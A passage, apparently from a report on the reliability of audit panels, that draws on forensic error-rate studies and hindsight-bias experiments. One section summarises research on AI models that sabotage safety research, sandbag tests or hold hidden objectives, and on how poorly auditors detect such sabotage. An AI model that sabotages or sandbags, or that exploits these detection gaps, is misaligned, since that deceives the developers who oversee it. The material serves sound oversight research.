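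These 72 examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of same-source pairs overall. If their errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion about 9% of the time, but the estimated rate is twice that because the same prints tend to mislead different examiners. Most of the pairs with the highest rates of wrong exclusion contained a distorted print that appeared to have a different ridge pattern. This is a mild form of the shared-evidence problem in Dietrich and List's model. Requiring two independent exclusions would still have cut the rate of wrong exclusions from 8.8% to an estimated 1.7%.

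The retest also measured how often examiners repeated their own decisions. They repeated 89% of their correct identifications and 91% of their correct exclusions, and most changes were to or from no conclusion. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. A different examiner reproduced 85% of the medium or easier identifications and 55% of the difficult ones. On different-source pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Much of the disagreement on a panel may therefore come from borderline cases that each member would decide differently on another day.

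A second examination is independent only if the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. The 2011 researchers propose sending second examiners a mix of identifications, exclusions and inconclusive cases, because examiners who only ever receive identifications can guess the first conclusion even when it is hidden.

When examiners disagree, siding with the majority can be a mistake. Monson and colleagues describe a palm print test in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus of exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of these cases. Examiners who demand strong evidence for an identification are usually right when they make one, even if most of their colleagues have missed the match. All 45 disagreements were worth investigating, and a majority vote would have rejected the 36 correct identifications.

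### What poor evidence does to the answers

Most black box studies use volunteers who know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead slipped 376 latent prints into its examiners' ordinary caseload over two years. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), a summary by CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reports that researchers graded 373 of these prints with software that scores image quality from 0 to 100. They called a print good if it scored above 65, bad from 45 to 65, and ugly below 45.

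| Grade | Prints | Correct | Wrongly reported no match | Inconclusive | False identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% | 0% |

With poor prints, examiners missed many more matches but made no false identifications. From good to bad prints, misses rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of "inconclusive" answers fell slightly. That share rose substantially only for the ugly prints.

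The examiners ran each usable print through a database and compared it with the candidates that came back. The correct source appeared in the top ten only 41.7% of the time. In all but two of the roughly 150 misses, the examiners reported no match because the search had not returned the correct source. The charity's engineer made a similar mistake when she took a gap in the log as proof that the agent had never asked. An audit panel that uses a tool to search millions of log entries can miss evidence in the same way, and testing its members only on evidence that somebody has already found for them would not reveal this.

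A missed match can also hurt an innocent person. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* describes the case of James Blackmon. Examiners concluded that a print from a murder scene was not his, but they did not find out whose it was. He was convicted in 1988 and exonerated in 2019, after examiners had matched the print to another man. Among the exonerations in which the first and final fingerprint reports were inconsistent, the most common failing, in 23 cases (29%), was that the examiner missed an identification because there was no suitable candidate to compare.

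### Three ways to count "inconclusive"

The low error rates in these studies depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. Monson and colleagues included them in the total but not as errors, which gives the same error rate as counting them as correct. For different-source bullets, that gives 20 false identifications out of 2,842 answers, or 0.7%. Of those answers, 1,861 were inconclusive. Leaving them out gives 20 errors in 981 definite answers, or 2.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 1,881 errors in 2,842 answers, or 66%.

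The table applies the same three treatments to cartridge cases and to the 2022 fingerprint test, without the unusable specimens and prints.

| | Inconclusive counted as correct | Left out | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different-source pairs** | | | |
| Bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Fingerprints, 2022 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 16% |
| **Same-source pairs** | | | |
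| Bullets | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| Cartridge cases | 1.8% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Fingerprints, 2022 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 26% |

Critics object to the first column. *A call for open science in forensics* points out that well over 40% of the comparisons in the firearms study were judged inconclusive, and argues that how each examiner defines "inconclusive" directly affects the measured accuracy. Examiners can avoid errors by declining to answer anything difficult. In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners varied widely in how often they reached a definite conclusion on different-source pairs, from 7% to 96% of the time. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between fingerprint examiners to unwritten individual decision thresholds.

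Some critics want to count an inconclusive answer as an error only when a panel of experts or the consensus of test-takers holds that the evidence was good enough for a definite answer. This is fairer than counting every inconclusive answer as an error, but it relies on expert opinion instead of the known true source. The 36 correct identifications that contradicted a consensus show that such opinion can be wrong.

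Defenders reply that "inconclusive" is often the right answer. Monson and colleagues argue that rust, damage or a hard surface can leave a bullet with too few marks for anyone to reach a conclusion, and that an examiner who admits this has made no false claim about the source. Their figures also include examiners (7% of the total) whose laboratories do not allow them to eliminate a gun from fine marks alone. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) similarly defend not counting inconclusive answers as errors in a handwriting study. They say they did not treat these answers as correct, because the answers still lowered the true-positive and true-negative rates.

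That defence works only if readers see all the rates, since a method that returned "inconclusive" for every pair would never make an error. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, therefore recommend publishing the share of each answer separately for same-source and different-source pairs, as in the table for the 2022 fingerprint test. No two error rates can replace this breakdown, because readers cannot work out the six underlying numbers from two.

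The full table also shows how strong each answer is as evidence. In the bullet test, examiners made identifications about 109 times as often for same-source bullets as for different-source ones. They answered "inconclusive" about three times as often for different-source bullets, so that answer was evidence of different sources. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) also found this in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, and concluded that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive answers to the defence.

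Firearms examiners can use three grades of "inconclusive", and some are much stronger evidence than others. In the bullet test, examiners chose the grade for some agreement between the marks about equally often for same-source and different-source bullets (9.0% and 9.4%), so it gave almost no evidence about whether the bullets came from the same gun. They chose the grade for some disagreement about ten times as often when the bullets came from different guns as when they came from the same gun.

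The first column gives the right false-positive rate for an audit, because an audit counts "cannot tell" as no adverse finding. That rate is misleading as a measure of examiners' skill.

### Missing answers

*Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons* reports 12 false identifications in 12,279 decisions by 226 examiners. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, note that 328 examiners had enrolled, so 102 returned no answers. Those who took part were supposed to judge 4,972 different-source pairs. They gave an identification, exclusion or inconclusive answer for only 2,560, and left the rest blank or called the print unusable. The 12 false identifications are about 0.5% of those 2,560 answers.

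Whether that figure is trustworthy depends on why the other answers are missing. Khan and Carriquiry first fitted a model in which an examiner's chance of answering was unrelated to whether the answer would be wrong, and the estimate stayed at 0.5%. When they allowed the two to be related, the estimate rose to 8.4%. It reached 28.4% when they also treated inconclusive answers as missing.

These higher figures are estimates, not measurements. The model behind the 8.4% starts from values fitted to the data, which imply that examiners answer about 60% of the pairs they would get right and about 1% of those they would get wrong. All 12 errors came from people who had answered most of their pairs, which Khan and Carriquiry see as support for a pattern like this, but those people also had more opportunities to make a mistake. Little other evidence was available, because the palm-print researchers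 had declined to release data on unanswered pairs. Khan and Carriquiry expect that better data would lower the estimates. Some of the missing answers are also harmless, since an examiner who calls a print unusable does not implicate anyone.

Their analysis does show that the published 0.5% is compatible with a wide range of error rates. The rate would be 0.2% if every missing answer had been correct and 49% if every one had been a false identification.

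Monson and colleagues did look for this problem in the firearms study and found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who withdrew early and those who stayed. All ten false identifications in that comparison came from examiners who stayed. This is some reassurance about dropouts, but not about those who never started. Of 256 examiners who expressed interest, 173 took part, and nobody knows how the other 83 would have done. The responses from the 2022 fingerprint test are publicly available, so independent researchers can at least examine that study's gaps.

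### Differences between a fingerprint and an audit packet

Even within forensic science, accuracy measured in one study doesn't necessarily apply to other laboratories. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate, but argue that the field relies on a handful of black box studies and has no standard method. The studies therefore measured the accuracy of an unknown mix of the participants' own techniques, and a laboratory cannot achieve the same accuracy by adopting a particular procedure.

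Audits differ from fingerprint comparison in more basic ways. A fingerprint examiner decides only whether two marks have the same source, and others decide whether anybody broke a rule. The charity's panel had to establish what the agent did, what the manager had allowed and whether a five-week-old spreadsheet was still "in use". Panels can make different errors on each of these questions, and the forensic error rates don't cover questions like the last two.

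The forensic researchers also had a physical ground truth, because they knew which finger had left each print and which gun had fired each bullet. Testers can establish a ground truth for an audit by running an agent themselves and keeping a complete recording, but only for questions about what happened, not about what an ambiguous rule means.

Nobody in these tests was trying to mislead the examiners. The lookalike prints were difficult because they happened to resemble each other. The records in an audit packet, however, may come from the company or the agent under review, and either could have a reason to leave something out. A panel's error rate on complete, unaltered records may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on records that someone has selected or altered.

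Missing evidence can lead fingerprint examiners and audit panels to opposite errors. A fingerprint examiner needs positive evidence to identify someone, so a guilty person usually goes free when a print is smudged or a search fails. When the alleged violation is a failure to ask permission, as in the charity's case, a lost record of a request looks the same as a request that was never made. The very low rates of false identification in the forensic studies therefore don't show that a panel would rarely convict on an incomplete log.

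## Human auditors tested on AI research and AI models

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors the records of AI safety experiments and asked which experiments the researcher had sabotaged. This task is much closer to an audit than comparing fingerprints is. The auditors did little better than guessing, even with detailed logs, AI assistance and permission to run experiments of their own.

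The experiment was meant to prepare for AI systems that do research themselves. Developers plan to automate much of their safety research, and a system with aims they didn't intend could secretly sabotage the experiments used to check it. Current models don't appear to do this unprompted, so a human expert acted as the saboteur.

### Ninety minutes with a research record

One researcher first answered ten new research questions honestly, choosing methods, writing code and reporting a conclusion for each. The same researcher then repeated nine of the projects, three of them twice, trying to change the main conclusion. This produced 10 clean packets and 12 sabotaged ones.

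Every packet contained the research question, the final report, the code and results, and a log of file changes and terminal commands. Auditors also received two audits of the packet by Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic. They could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026, rerun the researcher's code and carry out new experiments with no limit on computing costs. Each audit took 90 minutes of active work, not counting time when an experiment or an agent ran unattended.

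After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, each auditor wrote down a probability of sabotage, along with five specific guesses about what was wrong and how to fix it. The auditors completed one to ten audits each, 104 in all, and three to six people judged each packet. They learned the right answer after each audit. The first 11 audits followed an earlier procedure with less help, but leaving them out barely changes the results.

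According to the instructions, each packet had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The instructions defined sabotage as a deliberate action that leads an experiment to a wrong main result, and excluded reasonable errors that leave the main result intact.

### Telling sabotaged packets from clean ones

After 90 minutes, the auditors' median probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged packets and 40% for clean ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. In the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with about 3.2 for the fingerprint examiners in the 2022 test.

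The table treats an audit as an adverse finding if the auditor's probability reached a given threshold.

| Threshold | Sabotaged packets flagged (55 audits) | Clean packets flagged (49 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 (82%) | 36 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 (55%) | 17 (35%) |
| 54% | 28 (51%) | 15 (31%) |
| 70% | 12 (22%) | 10 (20%) |
| 90% | 2 (4%) | 0 (0%) |

At the 50% threshold, auditors flagged sabotaged packets about 1.6 times as often as clean ones. At 70% the two rates were almost equal, so the more confident accusations were no more reliable. The lack of false positives at 90% is weak evidence of accuracy, because a true false-positive rate of 6% could have produced none even if the 49 audits were independent. Auditors also flagged only 4% of the sabotaged packets at that threshold.

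The auditors' stated probabilities of sabotage were also less accurate, by Brier score, than answering 50% every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the truth (1 for sabotage, 0 for none), so lower is better. The auditors scored 0.264, compared with 0.250 for a constant answer of 50%.

Shenoy and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the AUROC by randomly resampling the experiments and auditors 4,000 times and recalculating it each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.37 to 0.77. The auditors may therefore have been unable to tell the packets apart, or they may have had a modest ability to do so, equivalent to a d′ of about 1. With only ten projects, a few can also change the result a lot. Leaving out the first four lowers the human AUROC to 0.51.

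The interval doesn't account for the possibility that another saboteur would have been easier or harder to catch. One person did all the sabotage and had already seen the honest result of each project, so they knew which conclusion to avoid. Two of the 12 sabotaged packets were also nearly identical. Shenoy and colleagues therefore offer their result as a "calibration point" and do not claim that it applies to research sabotage in general.

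The logs also left out the researcher's private reasoning and conversations with coding agents, and a few logging failures lost some actions. An auditor who can read an AI agent's reasoning might do better. More records helped in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), where an AI auditor looked for methodological flaws in research by automated systems. Its accuracy was 51% when it read only the final paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. But Shenoy's auditors already had logs and code, and they had to judge whether a flaw was deliberate, which is harder.

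More time may have helped a little. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90. The 95% interval for the change between 30 and 90 minutes is −0.13 to 0.24, so the true effect could range from a moderate loss to a large gain.

Auditors did not visibly improve with practice, although they learned the answer after every packet. This is weak evidence, because few people completed many audits and the later audits used different packets. Among the fifteen auditors who answered questions about their background, neither machine learning experience nor AI safety research experience was clearly related to how well they found the major flaws. Some experience groups contained only one or two people, and Shenoy and colleagues still think auditors with more safety research experience might do significantly better.

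Among the 14 people who completed at least three audits, the best average Brier score was 0.184 and the worst was 0.388. With so few audits each, much of that spread could come from luck or from some people getting easier packets.

About half the packets behind these figures were sabotaged. If auditors kept the same error rates where only 1% of projects were sabotaged, Shenoy and colleagues calculate that 1.6% of adverse findings would be right. Out of 10,000 projects, auditors would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 3,435 of the 9,900 honest ones. This calculation is illustrative, since auditors who expected sabotage to be rare might accuse less often.

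### Honest mistakes that look like sabotage

Auditors flagged about a third of the clean packets because honest research also contains errors, dead ends and questionable choices, which Shenoy and colleagues deliberately kept in. The researcher made a genuine effort on the honest projects but, like most researchers, had limited time and resources for checking the work. An auditor who found a real bug still had to decide whether someone had put it there on purpose.

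Errors are common even in published work. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263. In a separate test, the checker missed 40% of the errors they had planted, so the real number of mistakes may be higher.

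These figures limit how strongly a flaw can count as evidence of sabotage. If every sabotaged project and 99% of honest ones contain a mistake, finding one multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. More serious flaws are better evidence. Depending on the venue, Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged 24% to 36% of papers for a potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. If every sabotaged project had such a mistake too, finding one would multiply the odds of sabotage by between about three and four. From a base rate of 1%, that would raise the chance of sabotage to about 4% at most.

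A surprising result is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because experts often mispredict the results of honest experiments. Before six of the honest projects, three or four researchers predicted the answers to the main questions. Weighted by the importance of the questions, 40% of their answers were fully right and 33% were wrong.

For one sabotaged packet, one of the three auditors identified the planted flaw but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%.

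Judging whether a conclusion is sound is easier than judging whether somebody deliberately sabotaged it, but the experiment doesn't show how well the auditors would have done at the easier task. Some of their wrong guesses about sabotage may have described genuine bugs, but nobody reran the audited experiments with every proposed fix to find out.

### Finding the specific flaws

The sabotaged packets contained 33 planted flaws. Seventeen were major, meaning that they would seriously distort the main conclusion if left uncorrected, and 16 were minor. Because several auditors saw each packet, there were 155 opportunities to find a flaw. Auditors fully identified the flaw in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 (9%) and missed it in 114 (74%). A flaw counted as fully identified only if the diagnosis was precise enough for the proposed fix to work.

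In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged packets, the auditor found none of the major flaws, even partially. Auditors correctly flagged the packet at the 50% threshold in 30 of the 55 audits, so in at least seven of those 30, the auditor had not found any major flaw. Scoring only the verdicts would have counted all 30 as successes.

Auditors had fully identified 22 flaws after 30 minutes and 27 after 90 minutes, but only 13 of the original 22 still received full marks at 90 minutes. Some auditors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, although inconsistent grading could also explain part of the loss.

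Auditors found different flaws, so combining their reports helped. Shenoy and colleagues gave each flaw one point for a full identification and half a point for a partial one. A single audit scored 22% on average. Taking the better of two auditors' grades for each flaw raised this to 34%, and taking the best grade from everyone who had seen the packet raised it to 47%. Three 30-minute reports from different people scored 39% on the major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. Active human time was the same in both cases, but this excludes the time spent writing reports, and all the auditors had planned for a 90-minute session.

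Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar gain from combining AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. He did not measure how many false errors the systems reported, and accepting every reviewer's suggestions would mean accepting those too.

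A panel could reach these pooled scores only if someone could tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. On the sabotaged packets, the human auditors made 259 suggestions with a stated confidence, and only 64 matched a planted flaw. Their confidence was a poor guide to which ones matched, with a median of 30% for the matching suggestions and 20% for the rest. A majority vote would also miss most of the flaws that individual auditors found. At least one auditor fully identified 14 of the 33 flaws, but a majority of the auditors who saw the packet did so for only two.

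Taking the better of the two Claude Opus 4.8 audits for each flaw gives a score of 38% on the major flaws. The auditors had both audits and could add their own investigation, but their final reports scored 25%. This suggests that it is hard to choose between the two audits' findings.

Averaging the auditors' probabilities of sabotage might improve the verdict, but only slowly as auditors are added. In the bell-curve model, averaging three ratings with independent errors would raise the AUROC from 0.59 to about 0.65. Reaching 0.92, the value for a d′ of 2, would take around 40 auditors. The gain would be smaller if the same honest mistake made many of them suspect sabotage.

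### Human and AI auditors compared

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the packets to nine AI models working alone. The weaker models scored near or below the human auditors. The table shows the three models with the highest scores for finding major flaws.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Score with half credit for partial identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% | 22% |
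| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.74 | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.73 | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.65 | 27% | 32% |

All three models did better than the humans, but the sample is too small to show that they would on other projects. Shenoy and colleagues compared each model with the humans on the same randomly redrawn sets of projects. Astra's lead in AUROC was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.39, and Fable 5.1's was 0.14, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The evidence that the models are better at finding flaws is somewhat stronger. When partial identifications earned half credit, the models scored higher than the humans in at least 94% of the redrawn sets, though the intervals for these differences also include zero.

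The human auditors could run experiments and learned the answer after each audit, while the AI models had neither advantage. However, the humans could use only AI agents released by 1 June, which ruled out Astra and Fable 5.1. The researchers had also developed the AI auditors' instructions using packets from the first four projects, which might have inflated the models' scores. When the researchers left those projects out, the models kept their lead, with an AUROC of 0.75 for Astra and 0.79 for Fable 5.1.

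Adding a human to an AI auditor was not always better than using the AI twice. Combining the best grades from one human report and one Fable 5.1 report gave a score of 52% on major flaws, compared with 56% for two Fable 5.1 reports written from different instructions and 38% for two human reports. Humans fully identified one flaw that no AI model found even partially, and several models found flaws that every human missed. Thirteen of the 33 flaws, including five major ones, were not fully identified in any human or AI report.

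### Audits of the models themselves

Other researchers have tested whether auditors can find a problem by examining an AI model directly. These tests are usually games in which one team prepares the models and another team, which doesn't know the answers, investigates them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had teams with different levels of access to a model look for its hidden objective.

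Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added clean models designed to attract suspicion, which made it possible to count false accusations. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one is able to. A team of three or four people received five models and had to find which were sandbagging. Two were, and three were clean. The team had 160 person-hours in the first round and could question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. In the second round it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team did not learn its results between rounds.

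| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first round | Probability of sandbagging, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second, while random guessing would be expected to get two or three right. In the first round, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. For a rough comparison with Shenoy's auditors, we can pair each sandbagging model with each clean one and count how often the team gave the sandbagging model the higher probability of sandbagging. This gives an AUROC of 0.33 in the first round and 0.58 in the second, but each figure is based on only six pairs.

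Taylor and colleagues say that they tested too few models, with only one team, to estimate error rates. Their later analysis suggests that the team would probably have classified Oak and Yew correctly if it had had time to train them as it trained Cedar. They caution against giving this analysis much weight because they already knew the answers when they did it. Some false alarms would have been hard to avoid because the same training sometimes improved the clean models' scores.

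An Anthropic researcher who regularly audits the company's models did much better on an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three of the five models he audited sabotaged the company's work but had not been trained to conceal it, and the other two were benign. He worked with an automated auditor that produced about 2,100 test conversations, and he classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

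Human judgement mattered more here than in Shenoy's experiment. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of other conversations, many of which contained some odd behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. He also somewhat suspected the benign models, one of which had written a clearly false report in a test, but he found no further clear examples of sabotage.

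All five answers were right, but they came from one experienced person judging five models. The saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and some stated their intentions. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest error to be much harder to detect, which was the problem Shenoy's auditors faced.

### A panel that was almost always right

People can judge AI output very accurately when the evidence is good and they know what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five frequent users of AI writing tools to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or an AI model. Half were AI-written. The majority vote was wrong on one AI-written article, which gives a detection rate of 99.3% with no false positives.

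| Reader | AI-written articles identified | Human-written articles wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |

The majority vote of the five readers missed one of the 150 AI-written articles, about as many as expected if the readers had made independent errors at these rates, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. The third reader missed two in five articles, but this had little effect on the vote because the others seldom missed the same ones. In Shenoy's study, by contrast, 16 of the 33 planted flaws were missed by every auditor who looked for them.

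The task was easier because each reader had the whole article, so no missing record could mislead all five at once, and they did not have to decide whether anyone had acted deliberately. The panel was also selected. Russell and colleagues tested five people, found that one was almost perfect, and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. Four people who did not use AI for writing identified 57% of the AI-written articles and wrongly labelled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, slightly below the experts' 4.4.

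The AI-generated articles came from models available in 2024 and early 2025, and readers may find text from newer models harder to recognise. The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but its true false-positive rate could plausibly be up to about 2%.

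## Experiments on hindsight and knowledge of the outcome

Unlike the audits in the AI sabotage tests, most incident reviews begin because something went wrong, so reviewers know the outcome before they read the evidence. To measure how much this knowledge affects their judgements, researchers write one case file, give it different endings, and assign reviewers to an ending at random. One group reads that things went well, another reads that they went badly, and in the better designs a third group reads no ending. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the ending caused the difference.

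In the charity example, some reviewers would read that the charity missed the deadline, others would read that it found a backup in time, and the rest would read neither. Without that last group, researchers couldn't tell whether a bad outcome makes reviewers harsher or a good one makes them more lenient.

### Students and online volunteers

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students saw only the passage, while others were also told in one sentence which outcome had occurred, and for most of them this information was false.

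Students who saw no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who saw no outcome and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and stating an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the average rise was still 9.2 points.

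Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. An audit reviewer who knows that a deleted file was important may likewise give too much weight to small signs of its importance.

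Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Psychologists usually express such effects as *d* (not the d′ of the bell-curve model), which is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a *d* of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all its comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. The other has a similar title and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may share data.

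The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but fairly small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35 if the groups are the same size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, calculated an average *d* of 0.39 from 95 studies. If judgments of foreseeability follow a bell curve and 20% of people who don't know the outcome would call an event foreseeable, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 33% among people who do know it. The average covers very different tasks, however. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the effect varied with people's familiarity with the task, and that general-knowledge questions could produce unusually large effects.

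These averages concern hindsight bias, which affects how likely an event seems. The effect can be much larger in experiments on outcome bias, which ask people how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey's original experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of it online with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant learned whether the man or his physician had decided to go ahead, and whether the operation had succeeded or failed. They then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

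When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a *d* of 1.1. When the patient had made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a *d* of 0.77. The original experiment had found smaller effects, between 0.21 and 0.53, but its participants had judged cases with both endings, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Audit reviewers see only one ending, so the newer figures are probably a better guide to audits. Participants approved of the decision much less after a failure, but the average rating was still above zero, so on average they did not conclude that the decision was wrong.

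Many participants did not consider it a mistake to let the outcome affect their ratings. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether people should take the outcome into account, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". An organisation that wants its panel to judge only what the agent knew at the time must therefore say so explicitly. Even that may not be enough, since participants who thought outcomes should not count still gave lower ratings after a failure (*d* = 0.64).

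### Professional reviewers

Outcomes also influence experts judging work in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was permanent. Since every patient had been harmed, this difference was due to the severity of the harm rather than its presence.

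Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands. The supervisors averaged almost 20 years' experience as specialists. Each read six cases in which the symptoms fitted two diagnoses and the trainee considered only one. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered with antibiotics in one version of the case and deteriorated because of an embolism in the other.

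The supervisors marked the trainee's performance from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest pass. For the same reasoning, they gave an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25, a fail, when the patient did not. They also wrote more criticisms after a bad outcome, 2.35 per case compared with 1.80.

Their written feedback would not have exposed the bias. About 97% of their points concerned the steps the trainee had taken, and hardly any concerned what had happened to the patient. Every case contained a real oversight, so the criticisms could have been fair. Someone checking a panel's written reasons for outcome bias might therefore miss it. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, even though the diagnostic steps were identical.

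People who know about safety investigations may be somewhat less affected by knowing the outcome. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people descriptions of three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. They varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm, or died. Only 41 participants had expertise in patient safety or investigations, and the others were members of the public and healthcare staff.

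Across all participants, the average rating of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not rise, but they were already about 4 out of 5. The outcome had a clearer effect on recommendations to punish someone. Among the experts, six (15%) recommended punishment after little or no harm and ten (24%) after a death, a difference of only four people. Among other healthcare staff, the proportion rose from 13% to 25%.

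Other evidence on expertise is also mixed. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. They found significant hindsight bias in the novices but not in the professionals. However, with only about 16 professionals in each of three conditions, the experiment would have had about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of the average size Guilbault and colleagues found, so it gives little reason to assume that experienced reviewers are immune.

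### Negligence verdicts

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how knowledge of an accident affects a legal decision similar to an audit panel's finding. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a 30-minute recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. In one version, the city was deciding whether to hire someone to watch the bridge in winter, in case ice and debris blocked the river and caused a flood. In the other, the city had decided not to hire anyone, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the bakery had sued.

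Participants in both versions had to apply a standard legal test of negligence, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. For example, if a bridge operator cost $50,000 and a flood would cause $500,000 of damage, the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a flood is above 10%. The test depends on the probability before the flood, so whether a flood then happened should not change the answer.

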